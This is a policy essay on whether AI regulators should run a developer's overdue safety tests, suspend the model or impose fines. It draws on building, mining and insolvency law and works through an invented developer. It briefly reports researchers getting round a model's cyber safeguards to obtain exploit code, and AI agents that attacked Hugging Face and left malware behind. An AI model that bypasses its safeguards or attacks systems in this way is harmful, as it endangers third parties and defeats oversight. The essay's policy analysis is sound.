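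Uuk opposed copying the medicines rule immediately because there are too few AI evaluators. He proposed that experts give up all current ties to developers from the start, but that the Commission overlook past ties until August 2028. After that date, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the developer under evaluation.

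Under Uuk's proposal, an engineer who left one of Tarn's rivals six months earlier and has sold her shares could test Tarn's model in 2027, but someone in the same position probably couldn't in 2029. This seems a sensible compromise if the number of testers grows in the meantime. If it doesn't, the Commission may have to choose between an independent expert who has never run a serious cyber test and a competent one who used to work for a rival.

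He also proposed that experts should not work for any developer for 12 months after an appointment ends. This would reduce the temptation to write a lenient report in the hope of a job. It would also make the work less attractive, since a month of testing could cost an engineer a year of much better pay. The regulator might have to offer longer contracts or pay experts for part of the wait.

METR's investigators relied on free access to OpenAI's models while investigating OpenAI. They disclosed this, and the work would have been very difficult without that access. But an evaluator that depends on free access or computing power may hesitate to annoy the company that provides it. When a regulator appoints the testers, it should buy the computing power itself and add the cost to the developer's bill.

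No rule can remove every conflict of interest, so the regulator should also make the work easy to check. It could have a second team, with different ties, rerun 100 of the 5,000 attempts. If the first team reported that Tarn's model almost never broke in, but 30 of the reruns succeeded, the regulator would need a better explanation before accepting the result.

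## Who pays and who answers for the result

Testers, computing power and a second team to check the results could easily cost the regulator $2 million. Tarn should pay all of it but may not be able to, since a developer that has stopped testing its models may also be running out of money. If a contractor breaks Tarn's product while trying to make it safer, somebody has to decide whether Tarn and its customers get compensation.

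### Whole cost or extra cost

In England, a court can order an owner to repair or demolish a dangerous building under section 77 of the *Building Act 1984*. If the owner misses the deadline, the council may do the work and recover "the expenses reasonably incurred" from the owner, who also faces a small fine.

If a seller fails to deliver, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted for sales of goods, lets the buyer "cover" by buying substitute goods elsewhere. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-712*, the buyer must do this in good faith and without unreasonable delay. The buyer can then recover the difference between the cost of cover and the contract price, plus certain related losses, minus any expense saved because of the breach.

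Suppose a hospital agrees to buy servers for $100,000 and expects to spend $2,000 collecting them. The seller never delivers. The hospital buys similar servers elsewhere for $130,000 and pays $5,000 for urgent shipping, but doesn't spend the $2,000 on collection. It can claim $30,000 plus $5,000 minus $2,000, or $33,000, from the seller. That leaves it paying $102,000, the same as if the seller had delivered.

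This measure would work badly for Tarn's test. If Tarn could have run the test for $1.5 million and the regulator spends $2 million, Tarn would owe only the $500,000 difference. Because it saved $1.5 million by not testing, it would end up $1 million better off than if it had obeyed the law. Taxpayers would cover the remaining $1.5 million of the regulator's bill.

If Tarn pays the whole $2 million, it ends up $500,000 worse off than if it had run the test itself. The cover rule also aims to make the party that failed bear the extra cost of having someone else do the work. It subtracts the contract price because the hospital always expected to pay for its servers, whereas the public never agreed to pay for Tarn's test. Charging Tarn just the difference would be right only if the government had been paying Tarn to run the test, for example under a defence contract.

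#### Keeping the bill reasonable

A regulator that can charge everything to Tarn has little reason to keep costs down. In an emergency, section 78 of the *Building Act 1984* lets a council work on a dangerous building without a court order and charge the owner. But if the council could reasonably have sought an order first, it cannot recover its costs. Local Government Lawyer's *Emergency ahead! Works in progress* describes a case about work that Swindon council did in 2009. The court explained that the power is for dangers that need immediate action.

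If an AI regulator skips a warning but runs a test that Tarn owed, refusing to reimburse it at all seems too harsh. A court could instead refuse only the extra cost of hurrying.

The bill should also cover only the work Tarn owed. The UK Supreme Court's *Hastings Borough Council v Manolete Partners Plc* (2016) discusses a 1916 case in which the town of Rawtenstall told a Mr Place to connect a new toilet to the sewer. He didn't, so the town did it, using larger pipes because it was draining other houses too. His property subsided. The town could not use his failure to do the work as a defence, because it had done much more than he owed.

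That case was about damage, and the Supreme Court thought the outcome depended on its particular facts. But the same limit makes sense for costs. If the regulator uses its visit to Tarn to develop software for testing every company's models, Tarn should pay only its share of the development cost.

### Money set aside in advance

A regulator's right to bill a firm for safety work is worth little if the firm cannot pay. The US federal regulations in *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (eCFR, 1983) address this problem in coal mining by requiring companies to guarantee the money before they dig.

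Before disturbing any land, a mining company must provide a reclamation bond, which guarantees money to restore the land. The guarantee can come from a surety (a company that promises to pay if the miner fails) or from collateral such as cash. A regulator may also accept a financially strong company's own promise to pay, known as a self-bond.

The regulator sets the amount after considering the company's estimate, the terrain and the restoration plan. The amount must be enough to finish the plan if the regulator has to do the work. The regulator adjusts it as the mine grows or costs change.

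The regulator can claim the bond if the operator "refuses or is unable" to restore the land. It first tells the operator and the surety why it intends to claim the money, how much it wants, and how they can avoid paying. The surety may offer to finish the work itself. If nobody does the work and any appeal fails, the regulator collects the money and must spend it on the restoration. It returns any surplus, and the operator owes any shortfall.

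OSMRE's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1993), from the federal surface mining office, describes a question from Maryland's natural resources department about what a regulator could do if a forfeited bond did not cover the work. The answer was that the regulator could recover the excess from the operator, which helps only if the operator still has money. One inquiry does not show how often bonds are too small, but they can fall short because somebody has to estimate the cost before the damage exists.

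If a self-bonded company's finances deteriorate too far, it has 90 days to provide another kind of bond, but by then a surety may not want its business. An AI regulator should not accept self-bonds, because Tarn would be least able to pay when the regulator needed the money.

#### Whether an AI developer could post a bond

Tarn could post a bond for work with a predictable cost. If the regulator expects an overdue test to cost $2 million, and shutting down the service and guarding the weights for a year to cost $3 million, it could require a $5 million bond before Tarn released the model. If a surety charged 2% a year, Tarn would pay $100,000 annually, a small expense for a frontier developer.

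Mitigation is much harder to price. A filter might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If the fault lay in the model's original training, fixing it might mean training a new model for hundreds of millions. Nobody knows which fix is needed until the test is done, whereas a mining regulator knows how many acres it may have to restore. A surety would probably refuse to guarantee an unlimited amount.

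The regulator could raise the bond once the test had found a problem, but Tarn's investors might be leaving at that point, so the regulator should not depend on getting a larger bond. It could also cap its own spending on mitigation, and keep the model offline if a safe version would cost more than that.

Liability insurance pays the victims of an accident but does not pay for overdue work. Coal companies need both insurance and a bond. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for catastrophic losses even if they had been careful, but only up to a limit.

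A developer may be "judgment-proof", meaning that it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the law requires insurance, and the insurer charges more for riskier behaviour, the firm pays for the expected losses gradually and in advance. Studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that firms behave differently when they cannot pay for the harm they cause.

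*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers could insure one another through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. It also considers catastrophe bonds, which let insurers pass some of the risk to investors. This cover is expensive because investors put up the full amount in advance.

A mutual could also guarantee its members' safety work. If Tarn did not run a required test, the mutual could pay for it or hire testers, much as a surety can restore a mine. The other members would want Tarn to behave well because they would be paying. But they are also Tarn's rivals, so they should not choose the testers or see Tarn's secrets. And if all the members' models had the same fault, the members might all need money at once.

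*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends capping liability for developers that hold a safety certificate. Such a cap should not apply to the cost of a test that the developer failed to run. Otherwise the certificate would protect the developer from paying for work it should have done to get certified.

### When the developer is insolvent

In an insolvency, somebody must decide whether to fund safety work before repaying the lenders. The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court's decision in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019).

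Redwater, an oil and gas company in Alberta, had more than a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities when it went bankrupt in 2015. Most of the wells were dry. Alberta required Redwater to dismantle them and clean up the land, which would have cost millions of dollars more than the sites were worth.

Redwater's trustee, whose job was to sell its property and pay its creditors, wanted to disown the useless sites and sell the productive ones. According to an article on Mondaq, that would have left the dry wells to the industry-funded Orphan Well Association and perhaps to the government. Alberta's regulator ordered the trustee to dismantle them. The trustee replied that bankruptcy law let it abandon them, and that the orders were in any case only claims for money, which had to be paid according to their priority in the bankruptcy. Two lower courts agreed with the trustee.

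The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by five votes to two. The majority held that bankruptcy law protects trustees from paying for a clean-up with their own money, but does not free the bankrupt company's property from the company's duties. The clean-up was a duty to the public and to neighbouring landowners, not a debt to the regulator, so it fell outside the order in which creditors get paid. The trustee had already disposed of all the assets, and the sale money had to go to the clean-up first.

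Davies' *Top Court Rules Bankrupt Corporations Can’t Evade Environmental Obligations* (2019) points out that even lenders with security over the company's assets had to wait until the clean-up was paid for. Suppose a company's assets sell for $10 million, its clean-up costs $7 million, and a bank with a mortgage is owed $8 million. On the trustee's view, the bank would collect its $8 million and leave $2 million for everyone else. Under the ruling, $7 million goes to the clean-up and the bank gets the remaining $3 million.

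The two dissenting judges thought this undermined federal bankruptcy law. They would have let the trustee disown the sites and would have treated the orders as claims. The ruling can also hurt creditors with little power to protect themselves. According to a court brief from RM Eye Hill (2022), the receiver in a later Saskatchewan insolvency ranked a $20.3 million claim for orphan wells ahead of every other creditor, including municipalities owed about $2.2 million in taxes.

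According to another article on Mondaq, the decision could make it much harder for oil and gas companies to borrow from major banks. That is a real drawback, but a bank that might lose its money to an overdue clean-up also has a reason to ask about it before lending. Tarn's lenders could usefully ask whether its tests are overdue.

#### What this would mean for Tarn

The same reasoning would stop Tarn's trustee from selling the weights while disowning the duty to test the model. Alberta could also refuse to let a company transfer its licences until it had met its responsibilities. An AI law could likewise block the sale of a failed developer's model until the test was done.

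A step-in power could weaken the regulator's position if the developer goes bankrupt. In an earlier Canadian case about the paper company AbitibiBowater, the Supreme Court ruled that clean-up orders had to go through the ordinary claims process, as an article on Mondaq describes. Gowling WLG discusses the test from that case, which determines whether an order binds a bankrupt company's property or is only a claim. An order is more likely to be a claim if it is sufficiently certain that the regulator will do the work itself and seek repayment, as it does when it steps in.

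A regulator that paid for Tarn's test and then billed the trustee might therefore be repaid only after the bank. A legislature could avoid this by ranking the cost of overdue safety work first. A bond would be safer still, because the regulator could collect the money without waiting for the trustee.

If Tarn fails completely, people still have to watch for misuse while its service is running or, if the service is offline, protect the model's weights from theft until a buyer appears or a judge approves their deletion. This work costs much less than running a frontier developer, but a trustee may not want to spend anything on it.

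The money should come from Tarn's remaining property first, and then from the bond. After that, an industry fund could pay, as the Orphan Well Association does for abandoned wells. If ten developers each contributed $1 million a year, the fund could pay to guard several failed companies' models. But careful developers would pay for careless ones, so contributions should depend on each developer's record. If there is no fund, taxpayers will probably have to pay, because leaving the weights unguarded would be worse.

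Charges for safety work should stop once the danger has ended. Under the *Building Act 1984*, a council cannot charge the owner for fencing or watching a building once other work has made it safe. Similarly, a trustee should not have to pay guards after the last copy of the weights is gone. If Tarn has published its weights, guarding its own copy achieves very little.

### When the regulator causes the damage

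A contractor's filter might let attacks through, or it might block a hospital's harmless requests for a week. Australia's critical infrastructure law protects the officials who do such work, while Britain's building law focuses on compensating people harmed by the work.

Under Part 3A of the Australian law, the head of the signals agency, its approved staff and the police are immune from civil and criminal proceedings over anything they do in exercising their powers (Australian Government). A company that follows the government's directions or helps the agency is also immune from claims for damages, as are its employees and contractors, but only if they act in good faith. The clause protecting officials does not mention good faith.

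The Australian government must pay reasonable compensation if it would otherwise acquire somebody's property on unjust terms. This would probably not cover a developer's lost sales or a customer's losses while the service was down, since the government would not have acquired anything. Because the immunity clause does not name the government, a customer might try to sue it, but would still need a legal basis. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers notes that the main statute on judicial review does not apply to these powers.

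Under section 106 of the British Act, a council must fully compensate anyone it harms by using its powers, unless that person was "in default" over the matter that led the council to act. Arbitrators settle disputes. Hastings council's closure of the town's pier showed how far the "in default" exception protects a council.

#### Hastings Pier

Stylus, a company that ran a bingo hall and an amusement arcade on the pier, commissioned a structural survey in 2004. The engineers found serious defects. The pier's owner, a company registered in Panama, was responsible for the structure but did little to repair it. The council received the survey in January 2005 and left the pier open.

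In April 2006 part of the structure fell off. The council hired its own engineers, who reported on 16 June that large crowds would be unsafe. The owner's managers were still planning big events, so the council closed most of the pier that day under its emergency power. A court confirmed the closure on 12 September. Stylus claimed compensation for the business it had lost between the closure and the court's decision. When Stylus went into liquidation, the claim passed to Manolete.

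The UK Supreme Court rejected the council's argument that Stylus was in default because it had invited the public onto premises it knew to be unsafe. It reasoned that the council had acted because of the state of the pier and the danger from large crowds, and that Stylus was responsible for neither. The court called compensation an important check on the emergency power, because owners and tenants have no chance to object before a council uses it.

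That did not entitle Stylus to its full normal earnings. The arbitrator could reduce the payment because Stylus's bingo hall was on a crumbling pier and might have lost business anyway. The council could also have avoided the claim by going to court first, as *Dangerous/defective buildings and the role of the local authority*, in Local Government Lawyer, points out.

| Who suffers the loss | Australia, Part 3A | Britain, *Building Act 1984* |
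|---|---|---|
| The firm that failed to act | Compensation only if the government acquires its property | No compensation, unless the council's emergency action was unjustified |
| A customer or tenant who did nothing wrong | No specific right to compensation | Full compensation |
| A person the official sues or blames | Officials are immune; the company is immune if it helped in good faith | The council pays, and arbitrators settle the amount |

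The British rule is fairer to a hospital that uses Tarn's model, since the hospital had no part in Tarn's failure to test it. But if a faulty filter cost each of 3 million users $20, full compensation would come to $60 million, 30 times the cost of the test. A regulator that risked such a bill might never install a filter.

A reasonable compromise would protect individual testers who act in good faith and make the regulator pay, up to a limit, for careless work or for declaring an emergency without justification. Tarn should also be able to claim for carelessness, because its failure to run a test does not entitle a contractor to damage its service. If the contractor worked carefully and Tarn's failure had made the work necessary, customers could claim from Tarn under their contracts, as they could after any other interruption that was Tarn's fault.

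### What the developer still has to do

The contractor's test fulfils only Tarn's duty to run that test. Tarn should still have to report incidents, protect the weights and deal with the test's findings. In Australia, a government direction overrides a company's other duties under the Act only to the extent that they conflict (Australian Government).

Whoever controls a continuing task should be responsible for it. If the contractor runs the filter and Tarn's engineers cannot change it, the regulator should answer for its faults. But if those engineers notice that the filter misses attacks written in Portuguese and don't report it, Tarn should share the blame. A dated record of who controlled each system would prevent many later disputes.

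Someone other than the regulator should decide whether the work succeeded. After an Australian intervention, the agency's own head reports on how effective it was. The Inspector-General can certify facts about whether the agency acted within its powers, but an agency can stay within its powers and still do a poor job. At Hastings, the magistrates decided when people could go back. After Stylus repaired the structure under its own premises in 2007, the court changed its order to let the public in.

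An independent tester could check a filter's results against the targets in the regulator's order. If Tarn and the regulator disagreed, either could go to a judge, who would have measurements to consider instead of each side's assurances.

### Firms that wait for the regulator

Charging Tarn the whole cost of the regulator's tests may not be enough to make it run its own. Suppose the regulator's tests cost $500,000 more than Tarn's would, but leaving the work to the regulator frees Tarn's engineers to finish a new model a week earlier. If the new model earns $1 million a day, Tarn gains $6.5 million by not running the tests itself.

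If the law allowed it, the regulator could remove most of that advantage by refusing to let Tarn release another model until the overdue test was finished. It could also charge interest and overheads, and require a larger bond after each intervention. If it could prove that Tarn had planned the delay, it could seek a fine as well. CERCLA's punitive damages serve a similar purpose.

If a small developer cannot find testers, it might be better to let it buy a test from an approved body before the deadline than to make it miss the deadline first. Nobody yet knows how often developers would rely on a regulator to do their safety work, because no AI regulator has offered to do it.

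### When the regulator should leave

Unlike a single test, a filter can run indefinitely, so the regulator's order should include an end date, perhaps 30 days away. Any extension should require a new decision based on fresh evidence.

Mining regulators return a company's bond in stages, which gives the company a reason to finish. Under the rules on eCFR, a company can get back 60% of its bond once it has refilled and reshaped the land. It can get more once plants are growing, but the regulator keeps enough to pay someone else to replant. The regulator holds the rest until the company's period of responsibility ends, which can take years. The company must also advertise its request for the money for four weeks, and people whose interests might be harmed can object and ask for a public hearing.

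Tarn could take back its filter in a similar way. The regulator might release 60% of the bond once Tarn's engineers could run the filter without help and the filter had passed an independent test. The rest might follow after three months without a serious failure. If Tarn still could not run the filter after two extensions, the regulator should have to explain publicly why a third would be any different.

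## Doing the work or stopping the model

If a regulator can take Tarn's model offline until the overdue cyber test is done, it may not need a power to run the test itself. Tarn knows its own model best, and it would lose money every day the model was offline, so it would probably start testing the same day. The regulator would need no testers, no access to the weights and no way of recovering its costs.

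This objection is right about some models and developers, but it fails when stopping the model is itself dangerous, when nobody at the developer can respond, or when the regulator doesn't yet know what it is dealing with.

### Where suspension is enough

Aviation regulators already work this way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous activities, describes the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred the aircraft from flying in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return, and lifted the order in November 2020 after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

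The FAA did not need to redesign the aircraft itself, because Boeing had the engineers, the money and a strong reason to do it, and most passengers could fly on other aircraft.

Tarn would be in a similar position if it had not yet released its model and could afford the test. Nobody would depend on the model yet, so a suspension would only delay its release. A law could forbid release until the results arrived. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an American bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would do roughly that, fining developers $1 million a day if they release a model without going through a federal testing programme.

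An unreleased model can still do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, and one of the models behind them was unreleased, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported. A suspension therefore has to cover the developer's own use of the model as well as its customers'.

### Where suspension is not enough

If Tarn has published the weights, suspending its service leaves every downloaded copy running. Testing the model won't recall those copies either, but hospitals and power companies can learn from the results what they need to defend against.

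Some services are dangerous to cut off suddenly. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters switched it off, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez uses the disaster to show that the law must also deal with the state a system is left in after it is stopped.

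A hospital might use Tarn's model to check prescriptions overnight, with fewer pharmacists on duty than before. It would need time to bring staff back before the model was shut down. If an orderly shutdown takes three weeks, testers could do much of their work in that time.

An insolvent developer might not respond to a suspension. Tarn's engineers may have left, and the suspension would stop the income that could have paid for the test.

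When an incident is still spreading, the regulator may not know which model to stop. Hugging Face detected and blocked the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, even a regulator with the power to stop any model would not have known which developer to order. After the right developer has stopped its model, somebody still has to find any stolen passwords, scheduled tasks or malicious software the agents left on other people's machines.

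The regulator would still need a test result before it could sensibly let a suspended model return. Tarn would usually supply it. If Tarn could not or would not, the regulator would have to run the test itself, let the model return untested, or keep it offline indefinitely.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government has already used a stop power on a frontier model, though it had to borrow one from export law.

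On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

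The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

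Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but awkward. The government had not published its legal basis, but it probably used a letter that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. Rozenshtein also pointed out that controlling the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because they were foreign.

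The suspension lasted 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company, working with the government, trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

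In Anthropic's tests, which supported its side of the argument, every model could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic made these claims in defence of its own product, but other researchers could repeat the comparison between models.

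Supporters of suspension can fairly say that it worked as they would expect. Anthropic was solvent and competent, and it produced a fix in less than three weeks, faster than any contractor could have.

The government's choice of law caused much of the trouble, though. The danger was that somebody might use the model to attack computers, and an American can do that as well as a foreigner. Because the order sorted people by nationality, it was too narrow as written and became far too broad once Anthropic tried to obey it.

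The government also stopped the model while the basic facts were in dispute. With a power to test the model, like the European Commission's, it might have learned within days whether Fable gave attackers anything new. If Sacks was right about the danger, waiting even a few days would have been risky, and a short suspension during the tests would have been reasonable. But a step-in power limited to work the developer had left undone would not have applied, because Anthropic had not obviously skipped a test. It had spent weeks before the release testing its safeguards with the American and British governments.

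### What a stop power has to settle

Perez argues that stopping a dangerous system is mostly an institutional problem. A law has to settle what can be stopped and how, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In June the first point was fairly clear, since Anthropic could switch the models off, but the other three were in dispute.

Perez's survey of 40 AI laws and other governance documents found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could start again. The FRONTIER Act would fill part of that gap by requiring each emergency order to state the conditions for lifting it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

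Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because incidents stopped early may never reach a public database. Where someone could have stopped an AI system that was spreading false information or causing economic harm, the usual obstacle was a lack of clear legal authority, while for physical harms and AI agents it was a lack of technical means.

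A regulator that relies on stopping models may still need the power to have missing shutdown controls built. Those controls also need protection from attackers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown system.

#### Whether a court should decide

Anthropic has proposed that only a court should be able to suspend a model. Under a draft bill it showed to members of Congress in October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be imminent and about as severe as the FRONTIER Act requires for an emergency order.

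Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, compared this to workplace safety law, under which officials also go to court in an emergency. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that AI mistakes may be impossible to undo, so officials should take the model down first and argue later.

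thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes another critic, Nathan Calvin, who objected that the draft would apparently stop states from suspending dangerous models and set a very high bar for the federal government to do so. Federal officials would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and a judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

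American law offers a compromise. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order for up to 60 days when there is no time to sue. A similar rule for AI could let officials suspend a model for a week or two, after which they would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension.

The judge would then want evidence about the particular model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The government withdrew the order and issued a similar one. An AI regulator that suspended Tarn's model just because other models were dangerous could face the same criticism. The regulator could answer it with a test of Tarn's model, so people who want courts in control have a good reason to want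 someone to be able to run that test.

### Doubts about government

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use a stop power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the power immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. He also fears that developers would do whatever the law required and then stop competing on safety.

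His first doubt applies even more strongly to stepping in, since running a good test takes more skill than ordering a shutdown. But deciding when to order a shutdown also takes skill, as the argument over Fable showed. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a proposal that governments build up their expertise now, while nobody knows how powerful AI will become. A regulator that ran tests regularly would probably make better decisions about suspensions too.

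Others fear political use, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi also quotes. He thinks emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Raul (2026), who had signed a court brief on Anthropic's side, calls this punishment for the company's safety limits in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*. The defence secretary celebrated the export controls that followed in June, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply them to comparable models.

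A step-in power seems less useful for punishing a company than a power to stop its model, because a test leaves the company in business. But a hostile government might value the access, since its testers could learn a great deal about the company's customers and methods.

#### Creeping state control

A government could also gain control of AI developers gradually, without deciding to nationalise them. Testers might arrive for a month and then stay permanently. After adding a few filters, the regulator might expect to approve every change to the model, and eventually every release. HMP Birmingham is an uncomfortable precedent. The government took over the prison from its contractor for an initial six months and never gave it back.

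The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that this fear is plausible. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights on request. The department's new programme would recommend ways to manage or prevent superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported.

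Strict limits would make a step-in power less likely to spread. The regulator could get authority for one named task, with an end date and a duty to delete its copies.

A stop power can also grow beyond its original purpose, perhaps more easily. Officials who can keep a model offline can demand almost anything in return for letting it back. Bove (2026) reports that after the June controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That could involve much more than fixing one way around a filter. A regulator entitled only to run an overdue test has less to bargain with.

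#### Relying on fines

California and New York enforce their frontier AI laws with civil penalties, and there is a reasonable case for relying on fines alone. A fine takes little technical skill to impose and does not expose the model's weights. A court can order a refund if the regulator was wrong. But it is hard to set an amount that will make the developer act, because that depends on what the developer gains by waiting and whether it can pay.

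### One overdue test and three developers

The following case and its figures are invented. Tarn's cyber evaluation is 45 days overdue. It is more thorough than the test in earlier examples. Outsiders could do it for $4 million, while Tarn could do it in four weeks for $3 million.

Tarn earns $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, and has 3 million users. Each day offline would cost each user $1, after subtracting what they save on subscriptions. A suspension would therefore cost about $8.5 million a day. The regulator thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause $10 million of damage a day, so the expected damage while the model stays online is $1 million a day.

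The fine is $1 million a day. Outside testers need two weeks to prepare and four weeks to work.

#### The developer refuses

Tarn suspects the result will be bad, and it wants to sign a $200 million contract in 90 days. Waiting costs it $90 million in extra fines, so it waits, and the result arrives after 118 days. A fine above about $2.2 million a day would make waiting unprofitable, but the regulator doesn't know about the contract.

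A suspension would make Tarn start testing at once and produce a result in 28 days. It would cost Tarn $154 million and its users $84 million. Tarn would also be testing its own model while losing $5.5 million a day, which would give it a strong incentive to find nothing wrong.

Suppose the regulator steps in and Tarn delays the testers by two weeks. The result then arrives after 56 days, with expected damage of $56 million in the meantime, which is still much less than the suspension would cost. The suspension becomes the better choice if the chance that the model is dangerous is above roughly four in ten.

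Threatening to suspend the model might work better than either suspending it or doing the tests for Tarn. If Tarn believed the threat, it would start testing immediately, and users would lose nothing. But Tarn might doubt that the regulator would cut off 3 million people over a late test. A more believable threat would be to suspend the model only if Tarn kept the testers out.

#### The developer cannot pay

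Suppose instead that Tarn is insolvent, still has 1 million users, and takes in $500,000 a day. Its testers have left. A buyer will appear in 120 days and run the test itself.

The fine achieves nothing, because it only adds to debts that Tarn can't pay. A suspension protects the public, but it costs $1.5 million a day and may drive the buyer away. Outsiders could produce the result in 42 days, and the $4 million would come from a bond or from taxpayers. They would have fewer engineers to ask for help, so they might make more mistakes.

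If the regulator had some evidence of danger, it could suspend the model while it ran the test. With those figures, doing both would be worthwhile if the expected damage were above $1.5 million a day.

#### The developer disputes the duty

In the third version, Tarn is solvent again and honestly believes that its November test covers the current model. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Tarn is right.

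A fine could get the test done quickly if the law made no allowance for honest mistakes. A cautious Tarn would spend $3 million on the test under protest, and the result would arrive in 28 days. But Tarn would then be doing work it might not owe because it feared the fine. If the law excused honest disputes, Tarn could wait for a court to rule, perhaps for 180 days, without risking the fine, and then test only if it lost.

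If the regulator suspended the model before a judge ruled, a mistaken order would cost Tarn and its users $85 million even if the judge lifted it after ten days. With a step-in, the judge could rule while the regulator was still hiring testers, so a mistake might waste $200,000 of preparation. If the judge wrongly let the test go ahead, the regulator would later owe Tarn a $4 million refund. If the regulator instead waited for the judge before suspending the model, and the judge wrongly allowed the suspension, the loss would be $238 million.

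| Developer and tool | Days to a result | Cost | Expected damage in the meantime | Main chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses: fine | 118 | $118 million in fines | $118 million | Tarn runs an easy test |
| Refuses: stop order | 28 | $238 million in losses | Close to none | Tarn is eager to pass its own test |
| Refuses: step-in | 56 | $4 million, from Tarn | $56 million | Obstruction hides something |
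| Cannot pay: fine | 148 | $148 million in fines, mostly unpaid | $148 million | The buyer plays down a bad result |
| Cannot pay: stop order | 148 | $222 million in losses | Close to none | The buyer withdraws and no test happens |
| Cannot pay: step-in | 42 | $4 million, from a bond or taxpayers | $42 million | Testers lack inside knowledge |
| Disputes: fine | 28, or 208 if the law excuses honest disputes | $3 million for the test | $28 million or $208 million | Tarn does work it never owed, or the court takes too long |
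| Disputes: stop order | 28 | $238 million in losses | Close to none | A 40% chance that the stop was unjustified |
| Disputes: step-in | 42 | $4 million, from Tarn if it owed the test | $42 million | A 40% chance that the test was not owed, but a cheap mistake |

The rows for a disputed duty apply only if the test goes ahead. The stop-order costs do not include the few million dollars for the test itself.

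Different figures would change the ranking. A suspension would cost far less if users could switch to another model in an hour. It would also cost less if the regulator could restrict only the risky uses, for example by limiting cyber work to vetted customers. But if the 3 million users included most of a country's hospitals, the loss could be much more than $1 per user.

### When the model needs retraining

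Now suppose the test is complete and the result is bad. A filter won't be enough, so somebody has to retrain the model. Tarn could do it in 45 days for $10 million. Outsiders would need 120 days and $30 million, and would have only an even chance of success. Because everyone now knows the model is dangerous, the expected damage is $10 million a day.

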